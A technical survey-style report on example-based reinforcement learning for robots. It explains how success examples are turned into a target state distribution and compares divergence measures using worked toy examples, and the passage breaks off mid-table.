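# Learning from examples of success without a reward function: matching state distributions and minimising divergences

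## Specifying a task by examples of success

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's control program, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to act in ways that earn more of it. For many tasks, the hard part is writing the function that computes the reward. In example-based control, the user instead supplies success examples, meaning states in which the task is complete, and the agent has to work out how to reach such states. Most research on example-based control concerns robot arms and hands, in simulation and in the laboratory. Its theory overlaps heavily with that of imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's recorded behaviour.

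A user who wants a robot arm to open a drawer and leave it open could specify the task by writing a reward function, recording full demonstrations of someone opening the drawer, or supplying pictures of open drawers.

### What each option costs

The simplest reward for opening a drawer is 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. This requires an instrument to detect whether the drawer is open, and an arm that moves at random may never open it, so engineers add terms that reward progress. *Text2Reward* (2023), a paper on language models that write rewards, reprints an expert's reward for opening a cabinet drawer in simulation. That function adds up terms for the distance from gripper to handle, the grip on the handle, the angle of the gripper, how far the drawer has slid and how fast it moves, plus a bonus for the stage reached. In the code that *FOCUS* (2026) prints for a similar task,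 one term depends only on the distance x from gripper to handle, not on whether the drawer is open. It squares 1/(1 + x²) and doubles the result whenever x is within a threshold.

Such recipes transfer poorly between tasks. Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, originally used one reward written for a pick-and-place task with a wall in the way, and adapted it to other tasks by deleting steps. *Meta-World+* (2025) reports that on some of those tasks, optimising the adapted reward never produced a policy with a high success rate. Language models can now draft reward code, but the prompts in *RDA* (2026) include environment code that already contains a success condition, so someone still has to define success. For some tasks, people do not know what to write. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) said that they could drive competently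 but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well. *Recursive Classification* (Eysenbach, 2021) gives the everyday examples of a clean room and a door that is sufficiently shut.

A demonstration, which records states and actions from start to finish, avoids a reward formula but requires a demonstrator who can do the task. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, describe a person moving a robot's arm by hand while the robot logs its joint angles and torques. Copying the actions also assumes that the learner has the same dynamics as the expert. A robot with a low speed limit, for example, cannot reproduce the motions of a fast one.

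Pictures of open drawers are easier for the user to provide. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), who named example-based control in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, point out that a user can set up the scene with two arms even if the robot has only one, or search the internet for suitable images. For their simulated drawer task, they placed the drawer at random open positions, put the gripper on the handle, and used 200 such states to define the task. Eysenbach remarks that users can even be bad at the task, as long as they can look back and pick out the few moments when they succeeded.

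Specifying a task by examples of success saves the user effort but makes the task harder to learn. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (Ablett, Chan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a loaded dishwasher, an example that contains no information about the long sequence of actions that loaded it.

### States, policies and occupancy

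A state s describes the world at one time step, for example by the joint angles of the arm and the position of the drawer, or by a camera image. At each step the agent takes an action a, and the dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability that the next state is s′. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives step t the weight γ^t, so later steps count for less.

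Given a reward r(s), the value function is the expected discounted future reward from a state:

V(s) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t) | s_0 = s ], summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

A second version, Q(s, a), also fixes the first action. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value from the agent's starting states.

Most of the methods in this field rest on one further quantity, the state occupancy of a policy:

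d(s) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes d(s) as the discounted share of visits to s. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so the factor (1−γ) makes the occupancies of all states add up to one. Equivalently, if the process has a 1−γ chance of stopping at every step, starting with the first, d(s) is the probability that the agent is in s when it stops. The state-action occupancy, d(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s), also counts the action.

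Occupancy is useful because the whole expected reward of a policy can be written with it:

E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t) ] = (1/(1−γ)) Σ_s d(s) r(s)

The policy enters the right-hand side only through d. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing an occupancy, from among those that the dynamics allow. The restriction is a kind of bookkeeping. Whatever share of time the agent spends in s has to come from starting there or from arriving there:

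d(s) = (1−γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states and the sum runs over all preceding states and actions. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, build on an older theorem that each state-action occupancy obeying this equation belongs to exactly one policy, which one recovers by dividing d(s, a) by d(s). (They leave out the factor 1−γ, as many papers do; it changes the scale and nothing else.) State occupancy alone pins down less. If two actions have the same effect, a policy that always takes the first and a policy that always takes the second have the same d(s). Success examples contain no actions, so for them the state version is the one that matters.

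### A corridor with three states

A small example shows the main difficulty. A corridor has the states 0, 1 and G, and the agent starts in 0. It can advance from 0 to 1 and from 1 to G, or wait where it is. G is absorbing, so an agent that enters it stays there. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

A policy that always advances is in state 0 at step 0, in state 1 at step 1, and in G from step 2 onwards. Its occupancies are

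d(0) = 0.1 × 1 = 0.10

d(1) = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

d(G) = 0.1 × (0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.81

Dawdling moves weight away from G, as the second and third rows below show.

| | State 0 | State 1 | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always advance | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Advance or wait with equal probability | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Always wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The success examples | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No policy can place more than 0.81 of its occupancy on G, because the walk there takes two steps, which carry 0.19 of the total weight. Every success example is G, so if the examples are treated as a target distribution over states for the learner to match, no policy in this corridor can match it. A discount factor of 0.99 would raise the best occupancy of G to about 0.98, still short of an exact match. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that an exact match would require the agent to spend every time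 step in success states, which is impossible in most practical environments. A method that tries to match success examples therefore has to accept an approximate match, and the policy it learns can depend on how it measures closeness.

### The objective

Success need not be certain from a state; an image may leave it in doubt whether the drawer is open far enough. Write p(success | s) for the probability that the task is complete in state s. Eysenbach and colleagues define example-based control as the search for the policy that maximises the discounted probability of future success:

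J(π) = Σ_s d(s) p(success | s)

Putting in the definition of d and exchanging the two sums gives

J(π) = (1−γ) E[ Σ γ^t p(success | s_t) ]

The expectation is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective with the reward r(s) = p(success | s). The factor 1−γ is the same for all policies, so it does not affect which one is best. Example-based control is thus reinforcement learning with a reward that the learner never observes. The learner instead has a sample from p(s | success), and inferring p(success | s) from it requires an assumption about how the user obtained the examples.

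In the corridor, p(success | s) is 1 in G and 0 elsewhere, so the policy that always advances scores 0.81. From state 1 it would score 0.9, and from G, 1. These scores are the value function multiplied by 1−γ. They rise along the corridor even though the reward is zero in every state before G, and a learner can use this increase to choose its actions.

The phrase "probability of future success" can mislead, because J is the probability that the task is complete at a randomly drawn time step, not the probability that it is ever complete. If G in the corridor had an exit, a policy that reached G at step 2 and left for good one step later would score 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, a tenth of the score for staying there. That low score is appropriate if the task is to keep a drawer open, but probably not if it is to ring a doorbell. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018)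 lets the user choose among three queries: the event should happen at every time step (ALL), at one particular time step (AT), or at least once before the end (ANY). Under ANY, one visit to G would count in full.

### How it differs from goal-reaching and from imitation

In goal-reaching, the user supplies one state s\* and the agent tries to reach it. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, write the objective as maximising d(s\*). With finitely many states, this is the same as giving a reward of 1 in s\* and 0 everywhere else. Example-based control with a single success example reduces to this problem.

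With more examples, the user can convey which details matter. *Contrastive Example-Based Control* (Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with laundry. If the clothes are folded in every example but differ in colour, the learner can infer that folding is required and colour is not. The robot may then succeed in states that match no example. Eysenbach and colleagues built a task of this kind, in which the arm must reach an object whose size changes between episodes, so it can never reproduce an example state. Conversely, a detail shared by every example can appear to be required. In their drawer examples, the gripper always touches the handle, so the learner has no reason to treat that contact as incidental.

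Imitation learning starts from an expert's behaviour and has two classical forms. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each state. It needs no trial and error, but small mistakes can carry the learner into states missing from the expert's recordings, where it makes larger mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour, usually so that the learner can optimise that function. Several reward functions can lead to the same best policy, so the inference has no unique answer. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, calls this difficulty inherent to the problem.

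In the corridor, an expert who walks straight to G and stays there leaves a record with occupancies 0.10, 0.09 and 0.81, which a learner can match perfectly by walking the same way. Success examples contain only the destination, so a learner that has them must find the route through its own experience. However, a demonstrator's poor route doesn't affect them. If the expert waited in state 1 for a while, an imitator would learn to wait there too, but the pictures of G would be the same.

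### How the problem took shape

Abbeel and Ng assumed in 2004 that the expert's unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, r(s) = w · φ(s). For driving, the features might indicate whether the car has collided or is in the middle lane. The value of a policy is then w · μ, where μ = E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ] is the vector of expected discounted feature totals. If the learner's μ is within a distance ε of the expert's, the values of the two policies differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Their algorithm repeatedly finds weights under which the expert outperforms all the policies found so far, then trains a new policy on the reward defined by those weights. The algorithm may never recover the true reward, but the bound holds regardless. In one of their experiments, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, each feature marked one block of 16 by 16 cells,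 so matching features meant matching a coarse map of the state occupancy, up to the factor 1−γ.

In 2016, Ho and Ermon generalised the connection by proving that if the reward function is unrestricted, inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning returns a policy whose state-action occupancy equals the expert's. Exact equality is useless in practice, because a finite set of recordings misses most states of a large environment and the learner would have to avoid every missing state. Their method, adversarial imitation, instead penalises the difference between the two occupancies, which it estimates with a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell the expert's states and actions from the learner's.

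Both of those methods require an expert's whole trajectory. In 2018, Fu and colleagues traced this requirement to inverse reinforcement learning's usually unstated assumption that the expert triggers the desired event at every time step, which is the ALL query. Under the ANY or AT query, the expert only has to trigger the event once, and examples of the final outcome are enough. In 2021, Eysenbach and colleagues stated the problem in the form given above and learned a value function directly from the examples, whereas most earlier methods first learned a reward and then optimised it.

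Success classifiers have since come into practical use in robotics. In *PAKT* (2026), robots learn four assembly tasks, including inserting a memory module, from a reward of 1 whenever a classifier scores the current camera image above 0.85. Other recent work also rewards the steps that lead to success. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets the reward at each moment to the probability that the attempt will eventually succeed, and *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) rewards the agent for visiting states that led to success in earlier attempts. Both need a signal that marks the robot's own attempts as successes or failures, which a user who supplies only a handful of pictures does not provide.

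## From success examples to a target state distribution

The success examples are a sample from p(s | success), but the learner needs p(success | s). Bayes' rule links the two:

p(success | s) = p_U(s | success) p_U(success) / p_U(s)

The subscript U refers to the user who provided the examples. The examples allow an estimate of p_U(s | success), written q(s). The factor p_U(success), the share of the user's visited states that were successes, is the same for every s, so it cannot affect which policy is best. Nobody recorded the remaining term, p_U(s), which is how often the user visited s, whether or not the task was complete there.

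### What the examples leave open

Suppose a user completes a task by two strategies. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the examples show how often each strategy succeeded but not how often the user tried it. If half of the examples come from each strategy, both may be reliable, or one may fail nine times out of ten and the user may have tried it ten times as often. More examples improve the estimate of q(s) but don't help to estimate p_U(s).

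Their other illustration is a cleaning task. A person usually puts objects away on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works with shelves near the floor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of the examples show an object on the eye-level shelf and 10% on the floor-level one, and that both places are equally good. The person must then have used the upper shelf nine times as often, and dividing q(s) by p_U(s) would cancel the habit. But a learner that assumes the person used both shelves equally will conclude that an object on the upper shelf is nine times as likely to count as tidied, which fits the examples just as well.

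### Assuming that the user visited what the dataset visits

Besides the examples, the learner has a dataset of transitions, either an old recording or its own experience. Let ρ(s) be the share of state s in that dataset. The convenient way to fill the gap is to assume that p_U(s) = ρ(s), which amounts to assuming that the user has the same capabilities as the agent. Bayes' rule then gives the reward

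r(s) = p(success | s) = c · q(s) / ρ(s), with c = p_U(success)

This is a density ratio, the probability of a state under one distribution divided by its probability under another. A state gets a high reward if it is common among the examples and rare in the dataset.

Hatch and colleagues start from the same formula but interpret it as describing how users choose examples, with better states appearing more often. Under this interpretation, example-based control is as expressive as ordinary reinforcement learning, because a suitable set of examples can encode any non-negative reward function. A user who picks example pictures arbitrarily also defines a reward function, without meaning to, and including a picture twice doubles the reward of that state.

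Hatch and colleagues add that with finitely many states, the implicit reward is the number of times a state occurs among the examples. By their formula, this holds only if the dataset visits all states equally often. Otherwise one has to divide the count by ρ(s), which can change the rewards a great deal. Suppose the object is on the eye-level shelf in 2% of the robot's data and on the floor-level shelf in 8%. The rewards are then 0.9/0.02 = 45 and 0.1/0.08 = 1.25, times c. The reward for the eye-level shelf is 36 times as high, with a factor of nine coming from the person's habits and a factor of four from the robot's data.

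The assumption also fails if the dataset lacks a success state. The ratio's denominator is then zero, because the user has supplied an example of a state that, by assumption, they never visited.

The constant c matters only if the learner needs actual probabilities, for instance to recognise unlabelled successes in the dataset. Under the dataset assumption, c is the share of such successes in the dataset. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) sets the corresponding share by hand to 0.2 and reports that the results are not sensitive to this choice.

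Earlier methods relied on the dataset assumption without stating it. The event-based method of Fu and colleagues (2018) trains a classifier to separate success examples from other states. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the ratio it learns is proportional to p(success | s) only if those other states follow p_U. They also discuss a 2020 thesis by Nasiriany, which fits a density to the success examples and uses it to build a reward. Because the density is not divided by p_U, this reward draws the policy towards states the user visited often, whether or not success was likely there.

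Eysenbach and colleagues report that their method, which explicitly makes the assumption, still succeeds in experiments that violate it. This can happen because in tasks such as opening a drawer, any of the example states will do, so a learner with badly distorted rewards can still end up in one of them. The shelves are a harder case because the distortion sends the robot to the place that is more difficult to reach.

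### Preparing for the worst case

The alternative is to accept that many reward functions fit the examples and to guard against the least favourable one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) illustrates the general idea with a small prediction problem. Alice assigns hidden values to a ball, a square and a triangle, and the learner has to estimate a quantity that depends on them. The true value of that quantity is 0.39. The estimate that minimises the largest possible error is 0.2, which is guaranteed to be off by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward that fits Alice's feedback could have led to an error of about 1.64.

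Eysenbach and colleagues apply worst-case reasoning to the choice of a policy. Writing u(s) for the unknown p_U(s) and d(s) for the learner's state occupancy, they look for

max over π, min over u, of Σ_s d(s) · q(s) p(success) / u(s)

One can picture an adversary who sees the policy and then chooses how often the user visits each state to make the policy look as bad as possible. The derivation holds p(success) constant, so we can leave that term out until the end.

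For a fixed policy, the adversary minimises Σ d(s) q(s) / u(s) subject to Σ u(s) = 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to u(s) to zero gives

−d(s) q(s) / u(s)² + λ = 0

so u(s) is proportional to √(d(s) q(s)). To make the frequencies add up to one, divide by the overlap B:

u(s) = √(d(s) q(s)) / B, where B = Σ_s √(d(s) q(s))

The sum is convex in u, so this is its minimum. Substituting u back in gives

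Σ_s d(s) q(s) / u(s) = B · Σ_s √(d(s) q(s)) = B²

The squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions is H² = Σ (√d(s) − √q(s))². Multiplying out the square gives 1 + 1 − 2B, because d and q each sum to one. Hence B = 1 − H²/2, and the worst-case score of a policy is

p(success) · (1 − H²/2)²

The policy that does best in the worst case is therefore the one whose occupancy has the smallest squared Hellinger distance from q. This turns a problem with an unknown reward into one of matching a target distribution, and p_U no longer appears in it.

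The lemma in the paper gives the worst-case score as 1 − H²/2, omitting the square that appears in the proof. The best policy is the same either way, because the overlap B lies between 0 and 1 and squaring preserves the order, but the scores differ. With an overlap of 0.5, the score is 0.25 × p(success) rather than 0.5 × p(success). The derivation also requires u to sum to one but does not prevent the implied p(success | s) from exceeding one. This probability grows without limit in success states that the learner hardly ever visits, so the adversary sometimes chooses a user whose success probabilities are impossible.

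With a single success state s\*, B² is d(s\*) and the worst-case problem reduces to goal-reaching, so the worst case matters only when there are several success states. The adversary's choice makes the reward proportional to √(q(s)/d(s)), so a success state loses value as the learner spends more time there. Eysenbach and colleagues expect the resulting policy to visit many of the examples, not just the easiest ones, and so to keep succeeding if some later turn out to be mislabelled.

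The shelves show how far this protection goes. Suppose that the robot can keep the object on the floor-level shelf for 0.90 of its discounted time, or on the eye-level shelf for 0.40 because lifting takes it longer, or that it can mix the two. With the example frequencies from before, the three approaches lead to these choices:

| | Floor-level shelf | Eye-level shelf | Total time tidied |
|---|---|---|---|
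| Knowing that both shelves are equally good | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Assuming that the user visited what the dataset visits | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Preparing for the worst case | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The worst-case policy does only slightly better than the one based on the dataset assumption. Its target is q, which has 90% of its probability on the upper shelf because of the user's habits. The method removes the need to know p_U, but the learner still inherits the user's preferences through the examples.

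In practice, Eysenbach and colleagues keep the dataset assumption rather than solve the max-min problem, and they let the agent refresh the dataset as it learns, which has a similar effect. They tested this on a two-dimensional navigation task with two clusters of success states. An agent trained on a fixed, uniform dataset went straight to the nearer cluster. When they periodically collected new data with the current policy, the final policy visited both clusters. A success state that the agent visits often becomes common in the dataset, so ρ(s) rises and the reward q(s)/ρ(s) falls.

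Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that the worst-case solution is a fixed point of this procedure, meaning that another round of training need not change it. But the proof holds only if the learner's occupancy equals q exactly, because the ratio is then the same everywhere and every policy is equally good. The argument fails if the learner spends part of its time travelling and divides the rest among the success states in the right proportions. All success states then carry the same reward and the states on the way carry none, so the best response is to go to whichever success state is quickest to reach and stay there. They call the result quite weak, and the navigation experiment is better evidence.

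### An expert who teleports

In *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022) arrive at a matching problem differently. They take the logarithm of the original objective, which leaves the best policy unchanged, and derive a lower bound on that logarithm.

The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

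log Σ d(s) p(success | s) ≥ Σ d(s) log p(success | s)

Bayes' rule replaces p(success | s) with q(s) p_U(success) / p_U(s). Multiplying and dividing by d(s) inside the logarithm then splits the right-hand side into three terms:

−KL(d ‖ q) + KL(d ‖ p_U) + log p_U(success)

KL(a ‖ b) = Σ a(s) log(a(s)/b(s)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Since KL(d ‖ p_U) cannot be negative, dropping it leaves a valid lower bound:

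log Σ d(s) p(success | s) ≥ −KL(d ‖ q) + log p_U(success)

The last term does not depend on the policy, so maximising the bound means minimising the reverse KL divergence, KL(d ‖ q), which penalises the learner for visiting states outside the target distribution.

Ma and colleagues offer a picture to go with this. They treat q as the occupancy of an expert who can teleport to any success state in one time step, and the learner as an imitator who has to obey the dynamics. Any method that imitates an expert from states alone can then learn from success examples without modification. (Strictly, an expert who needs one step still spends a share 1−γ of the discounted time at the start. To have the occupancy q, the expert has to be in a success state from the beginning.)

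The dropped term contained the unknown p_U, so the bound holds whatever the user's habits were. The price is that the best policy under the bound can differ from the best policy for the task. Take a drawer that counts as open with probability 1 when it is fully open and 0.5 when it is half open, and a user who visited both states equally often. Then p_U(success) is 0.75, and two thirds of the examples show a fully open drawer. Leaving aside the time it takes to get there, compare a robot that always keeps the drawer fully open with one that reproduces the mixture in the examples:

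| | Always fully open | Same mixture as the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1 | 0.83 |
| Its logarithm | 0 | −0.18 |
| After Jensen's inequality | 0 | −0.23 |
| After dropping KL(d ‖ p_U) | −0.69 | −0.29 |

After applying Jensen's inequality, the robot that always succeeds still ranks above the one that imitates the examples. Dropping the KL term reverses that order. In this case a policy can match the target state distribution exactly, but that policy is not the best one.

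A more basic problem is that the bound can be minus infinity for every policy. In the three-state corridor, the start state never counts as success, so log p(success | s) is minus infinity there, and every policy spends at least a tenth of its discounted time in it. The bound is therefore minus infinity both for the policy that always advances and for the one that always waits. It still holds, but it can't be used to tell a good policy from a bad one. The same happens in any task where the agent might start in a state that is never a success, which includes nearly every task worth learning. Ma and colleagues do assume that the dataset contains every state in the target, but the bound is finite only if the target contains every state the learner visits, and a collection of success examples doesn't include all of those states.

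### How smoothing rescues the bound

The method works in practice because it replaces the zeros in the target with positive estimates. For large state spaces, Ma and colleagues train a discriminator to tell target states from dataset states and compute the reward log(q(s)/ρ(s)) from its output. This output lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the reward is finite even in a state that no success example resembles. How negative it gets depends on the network, its regularisation and the length of training, none of which the derivation covers.

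They also ran a small gridworld experiment with a single success state, so the target was 1 in that cell and 0 in all the others. The learned policy reached the goal in the fewest possible steps. Its occupancy was about 0.915 at the goal and at most 0.01 in any other cell, which fits a walk of about nine steps with a discount factor of 0.99. The code printed in the paper takes the logarithm of the target divided by the dataset occupancy, which would be minus infinity in every cell except the goal. Presumably the code they ran replaced the zeros with small positive values.

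Agarwal, Stone and colleagues (2023), in *f-Policy Gradients*, do this explicitly: they raise zero probabilities in the target to a small number ε. Applied to the corridor, this turns the target into (ε, ε, 1−2ε), and minimising the reverse KL becomes the same as maximising

d(G) · log((1−2ε)/ε) + entropy(d)

where entropy(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s) is larger the more evenly the learner spreads its time. The first term is the original objective with a positive weight. The second is a bonus for being in many different states, which the user never asked for, and ε sets the balance. With ε = 0.01, the reverse KL is 0.27 for the policy that always advances and 0.67 for the one that advances or waits with equal probability, so the better policy wins. With ε = 0.2, the values are 0.10 and 0.01, and dawdling wins.

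Agarwal and colleagues prove more generally that minimising KL(learner ‖ target) maximises the expected logarithm of the target plus the entropy of the learner's state visits. (They call this divergence the forward KL, whereas this report calls it the reverse KL.) In a gridworld where the agent had to get around a wall, minimising this divergence produced a policy that spread its visits widely, while minimising KL(target ‖ learner) produced the optimal policy.

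Smoothing can also help in the opposite case, where the dataset lacks a success state. *Offline Imitation from Observations via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) replaces ρ(s) in the denominator of the ratio with (1−α)ρ(s) + αq(s), for a small positive α. The reward then stays finite in states that occur only in the target. This doesn't help with the states between the start and the goal, where the numerator is zero.

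### When no policy can match the target

Travel time rules out an exact match in most tasks, and some features of the success states are also beyond the agent's control. In the task where Eysenbach and colleagues vary the size of the object between episodes, the environment determines how often each size occurs, and no policy can shift those proportions towards the ones in the examples. Other success states exclude each other. If some pictures show a cup on the left of the table and others show it on the right, a robot can match both only by choosing a side at random or by carrying the cup back and forth.

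The remaining step is to find the closest occupancy that the dynamics allow. *Semismooth Newton methods for degenerate polyhedral projection* (2026) states one version of this problem, which is to find the attainable occupancy with the smallest squared difference from an occupancy prescribed for every state and action. The attainable occupancies form a convex set, so exactly one of them is closest. Under another measure of difference, a different occupancy may be closest, which would give a different policy.

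The original objective weights time in each state by its probability of success, regardless of proportions, so it differs from all of these measures. With one certain success state, minimising the squared Hellinger distance maximises the time spent there, which agrees with the original objective. With several, a matching method will sacrifice some success to resemble the examples more closely, as when the robot with the two shelves reached 0.50 instead of 0.90.

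The target distribution gives zero probability to the states on the way to success, and how the learner should treat those states depends on what the zero means. If the learner is imitating the teleporting expert, every such state is a deviation. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* instead treats the success example as the last state of an expert's recording whose earlier states are all missing. The zero is then only a gap in the data, and the learner should give credit to states that lead to success even though no example contains them. A discriminator trained on success examples penalises states less if they look like the examples, such as one with the gripper on the handle of a closed drawer, whether or not they lead to success.

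## Measuring the distance between state distributions

A learner that can't match its target exactly needs a rule for which mismatches matter most. Most methods take that rule from one family, the f-divergences, which compare two distributions state by state. With q for the target distribution, d for the learner's occupancy and x(s) = q(s)/d(s) for the density ratio,

D_f = Σ_s d(s) f(x(s))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the learner matches the target, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. Otherwise Jensen's inequality keeps it from going negative. Where d(s) is zero and q(s) is not, the term takes its limit as d(s) shrinks. Adversarial imitation can in principle minimise any member of the family, a point that *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) develops.

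| Measure | f(x) | Learner visits a state the target lacks | Learner never visits a state in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | x log x | finite | infinite |
| Reverse KL | −log x | infinite | finite |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ [x log x − (x+1) log((x+1)/2)] | finite | finite |
| Squared Hellinger | (√x − 1)² | finite | finite |
| Chi-squared | (x − 1)² | finite | infinite |
| Total variation | ½ abs(x − 1) | finite | finite |

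The last two columns follow from how f behaves when x is 0 or very large. In a state that the target lacks, x is 0 and −log x is infinite. In a target state that the learner hardly visits, x is very large. The term d(s) f(x) equals q(s) f(x)/x, and f(x)/x grows without limit for x log x and (x − 1)² but not for the other four.

Papers name these divergences inconsistently. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses the ratio above, although its Jensen–Shannon divergence is twice the usual one. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) lists its functions for the inverted ratio, learner over expert, so x log x appears there as the reverse KL. Inverting the ratio doesn't change Jensen–Shannon, squared Hellinger or total variation, which are symmetric, but it turns chi-squared into a different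 measure. Burnwal and colleagues describe the best-known method, Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation, as minimising the reverse KL, while Ke and colleagues derive the Jensen–Shannon divergence for it.

### Counting how far probability has to move

An f-divergence takes no account of which states are near each other. The Wasserstein distance does, and for that it needs a cost c(s, s′) of moving probability from s to s′. A transport plan Γ(s, s′) specifies how much probability moves from each s to each s′, so that its row sums are d and its column sums are q. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

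W(d, q) = min over Γ of Σ Γ(s, s′) c(s, s′)

In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) consider two distributions, each concentrated on a different single point. W is the distance between the points, while the KL divergence is infinite. They stress that the cost is a modelling choice, and changing it changes which states count as a good match. If the cost is 1 between any two different states, W is the total variation.

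### The corridor, measured seven ways

In the three-state corridor, where every success example is G, a learner that always advances has occupancies 0.10, 0.09 and 0.81. Its density ratio is 0 in the first two states and 1/0.81 in G, so every f-divergence reduces to

0.19 f(0) + 0.81 f(1/0.81)

For the Wasserstein distance, we measure how far apart two states are by the number of steps between them. The learner's probability of 0.10 in state 0 has to move two steps and its 0.09 in state 1 has to move one, so the distance is 0.10 × 2 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.29. The table adds three worse policies, including one that walks to state 1 and stops there.

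| | Always advance | Advance or wait with equal probability | Stop in state 1 | Always wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.211 | 0.40 | infinite | infinite |
| Reverse KL (nats) | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon (nats) | 0.071 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.20 | 0.36 | 2 | 2 |
| Chi-squared | 0.23 | 0.49 | infinite | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.19 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
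| Wasserstein (steps) | 0.29 | 0.51 | 1.1 | 2 |

The values cannot be compared between rows because their scales differ. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and the forward KL here is −log 0.81. Jensen–Shannon cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, so 0.071 is roughly a tenth of its maximum. Squared Hellinger ranges from 0 to 2. Total variation is the easiest to interpret because it is the share of discounted time spent outside G, or one minus the objective of example-based control. The reverse KL is again infinite for every policy because each one starts outside the examples.

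Except for the reverse KL, all the f-divergences decrease as the learner spends more time in G. With a single success state, the same policy therefore minimises all of them, and the choice between them affects how training proceeds but not which policy it should reach.

Training often begins in situations like those in the two right-hand columns. Neither policy reaches G, so the learner's distribution and the target have no state in common (their supports are disjoint). Walking to state 1 is progress, but it changes none of the f-divergences. Three stay at their maximum and the other three at infinity. Only the Wasserstein distance falls, from 2 to 1.1. Zhu and colleagues describe the same failure early in adversarial imitation training, when the learner visits states the expert never visited. The discriminator then separates the two perfectly, and its output gives the policy almost no guidance.

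This advantage comes from the cost function. When the target is a single state G, the only possible plan moves all the probability mass to G, so W = Σ d(s) c(s, G). Minimising W is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of minus the distance to the goal, much like the distance terms engineers write by hand.

The Wasserstein distance can also mislead a learner if the underlying distance between states ignores obstacles. Suppose the goal is 1 metre away behind a wall, and the way round takes ten steps, the first beside the wall and the other nine at 3 metres from the goal. With γ = 0.9 and straight-line distance, the Wasserstein distance is 1 for standing still and 0.1 × 1 + 0.55 × 3 = 1.75 for walking round. A learner minimising it would therefore prefer to stand still, while one minimising total variation would prefer to walk round. Measuring distance in steps along the open path would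 fix this, but a learner that knew those step counts would already know most of the way.

### Two goals at different distances

Measures that agree on one success state can disagree on two. Put five states in a line: A, the start, two states on the way, and B. A is one step from the start and B is three. Half of the success examples show A and half show B, and both are certain successes. The policy heads for A with probability h, otherwise for B, and stays where it arrives. With γ = 0.9,

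d(A) = 0.9h and d(B) = 0.729(1 − h)

Discounted success is the sum of the two, 0.729 + 0.171h, which peaks at 0.90 when h = 1. A learner that maximises only this quantity always goes to A.

Matching the examples gives different answers. The forward KL is, up to a constant, −½ log d(A) − ½ log d(B). Taking logarithms turns the factors 0.9 and 0.729 into additive constants, leaving −½ log h − ½ log(1 − h), which is smallest at h = 0.5. This minimum doesn't depend on the distances, so minimising the forward KL would send the learner to B half the time even if B were a hundred steps away.

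Squared Hellinger, which came from the worst-case argument about the user's habits, is smallest when √d(A) + √d(B) is largest. This happens at h/(1 − h) = 0.9/0.729, or h = 0.55. These odds of heading for A equal the ratio of the time the learner could spend at A to the time it could spend at B, so it makes fewer attempts at the goal that is harder to reach. Chi-squared favours B instead, with h = 0.47, because it penalises a shortfall at B so heavily that the learner makes extra attempts to reach it. Under total variation, time at a goal counts only up to that goal's share of the examples. The learner therefore heads for A just often enough to spend half its time there, and otherwise heads for B.

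The reverse KL needs smoothing, so each of the three states outside the goals has a target probability of 0.0001. The table shows the results when B is three steps away and when it is thirty steps away.

| | B three steps away: h | Discounted success | B thirty steps away: h | Discounted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
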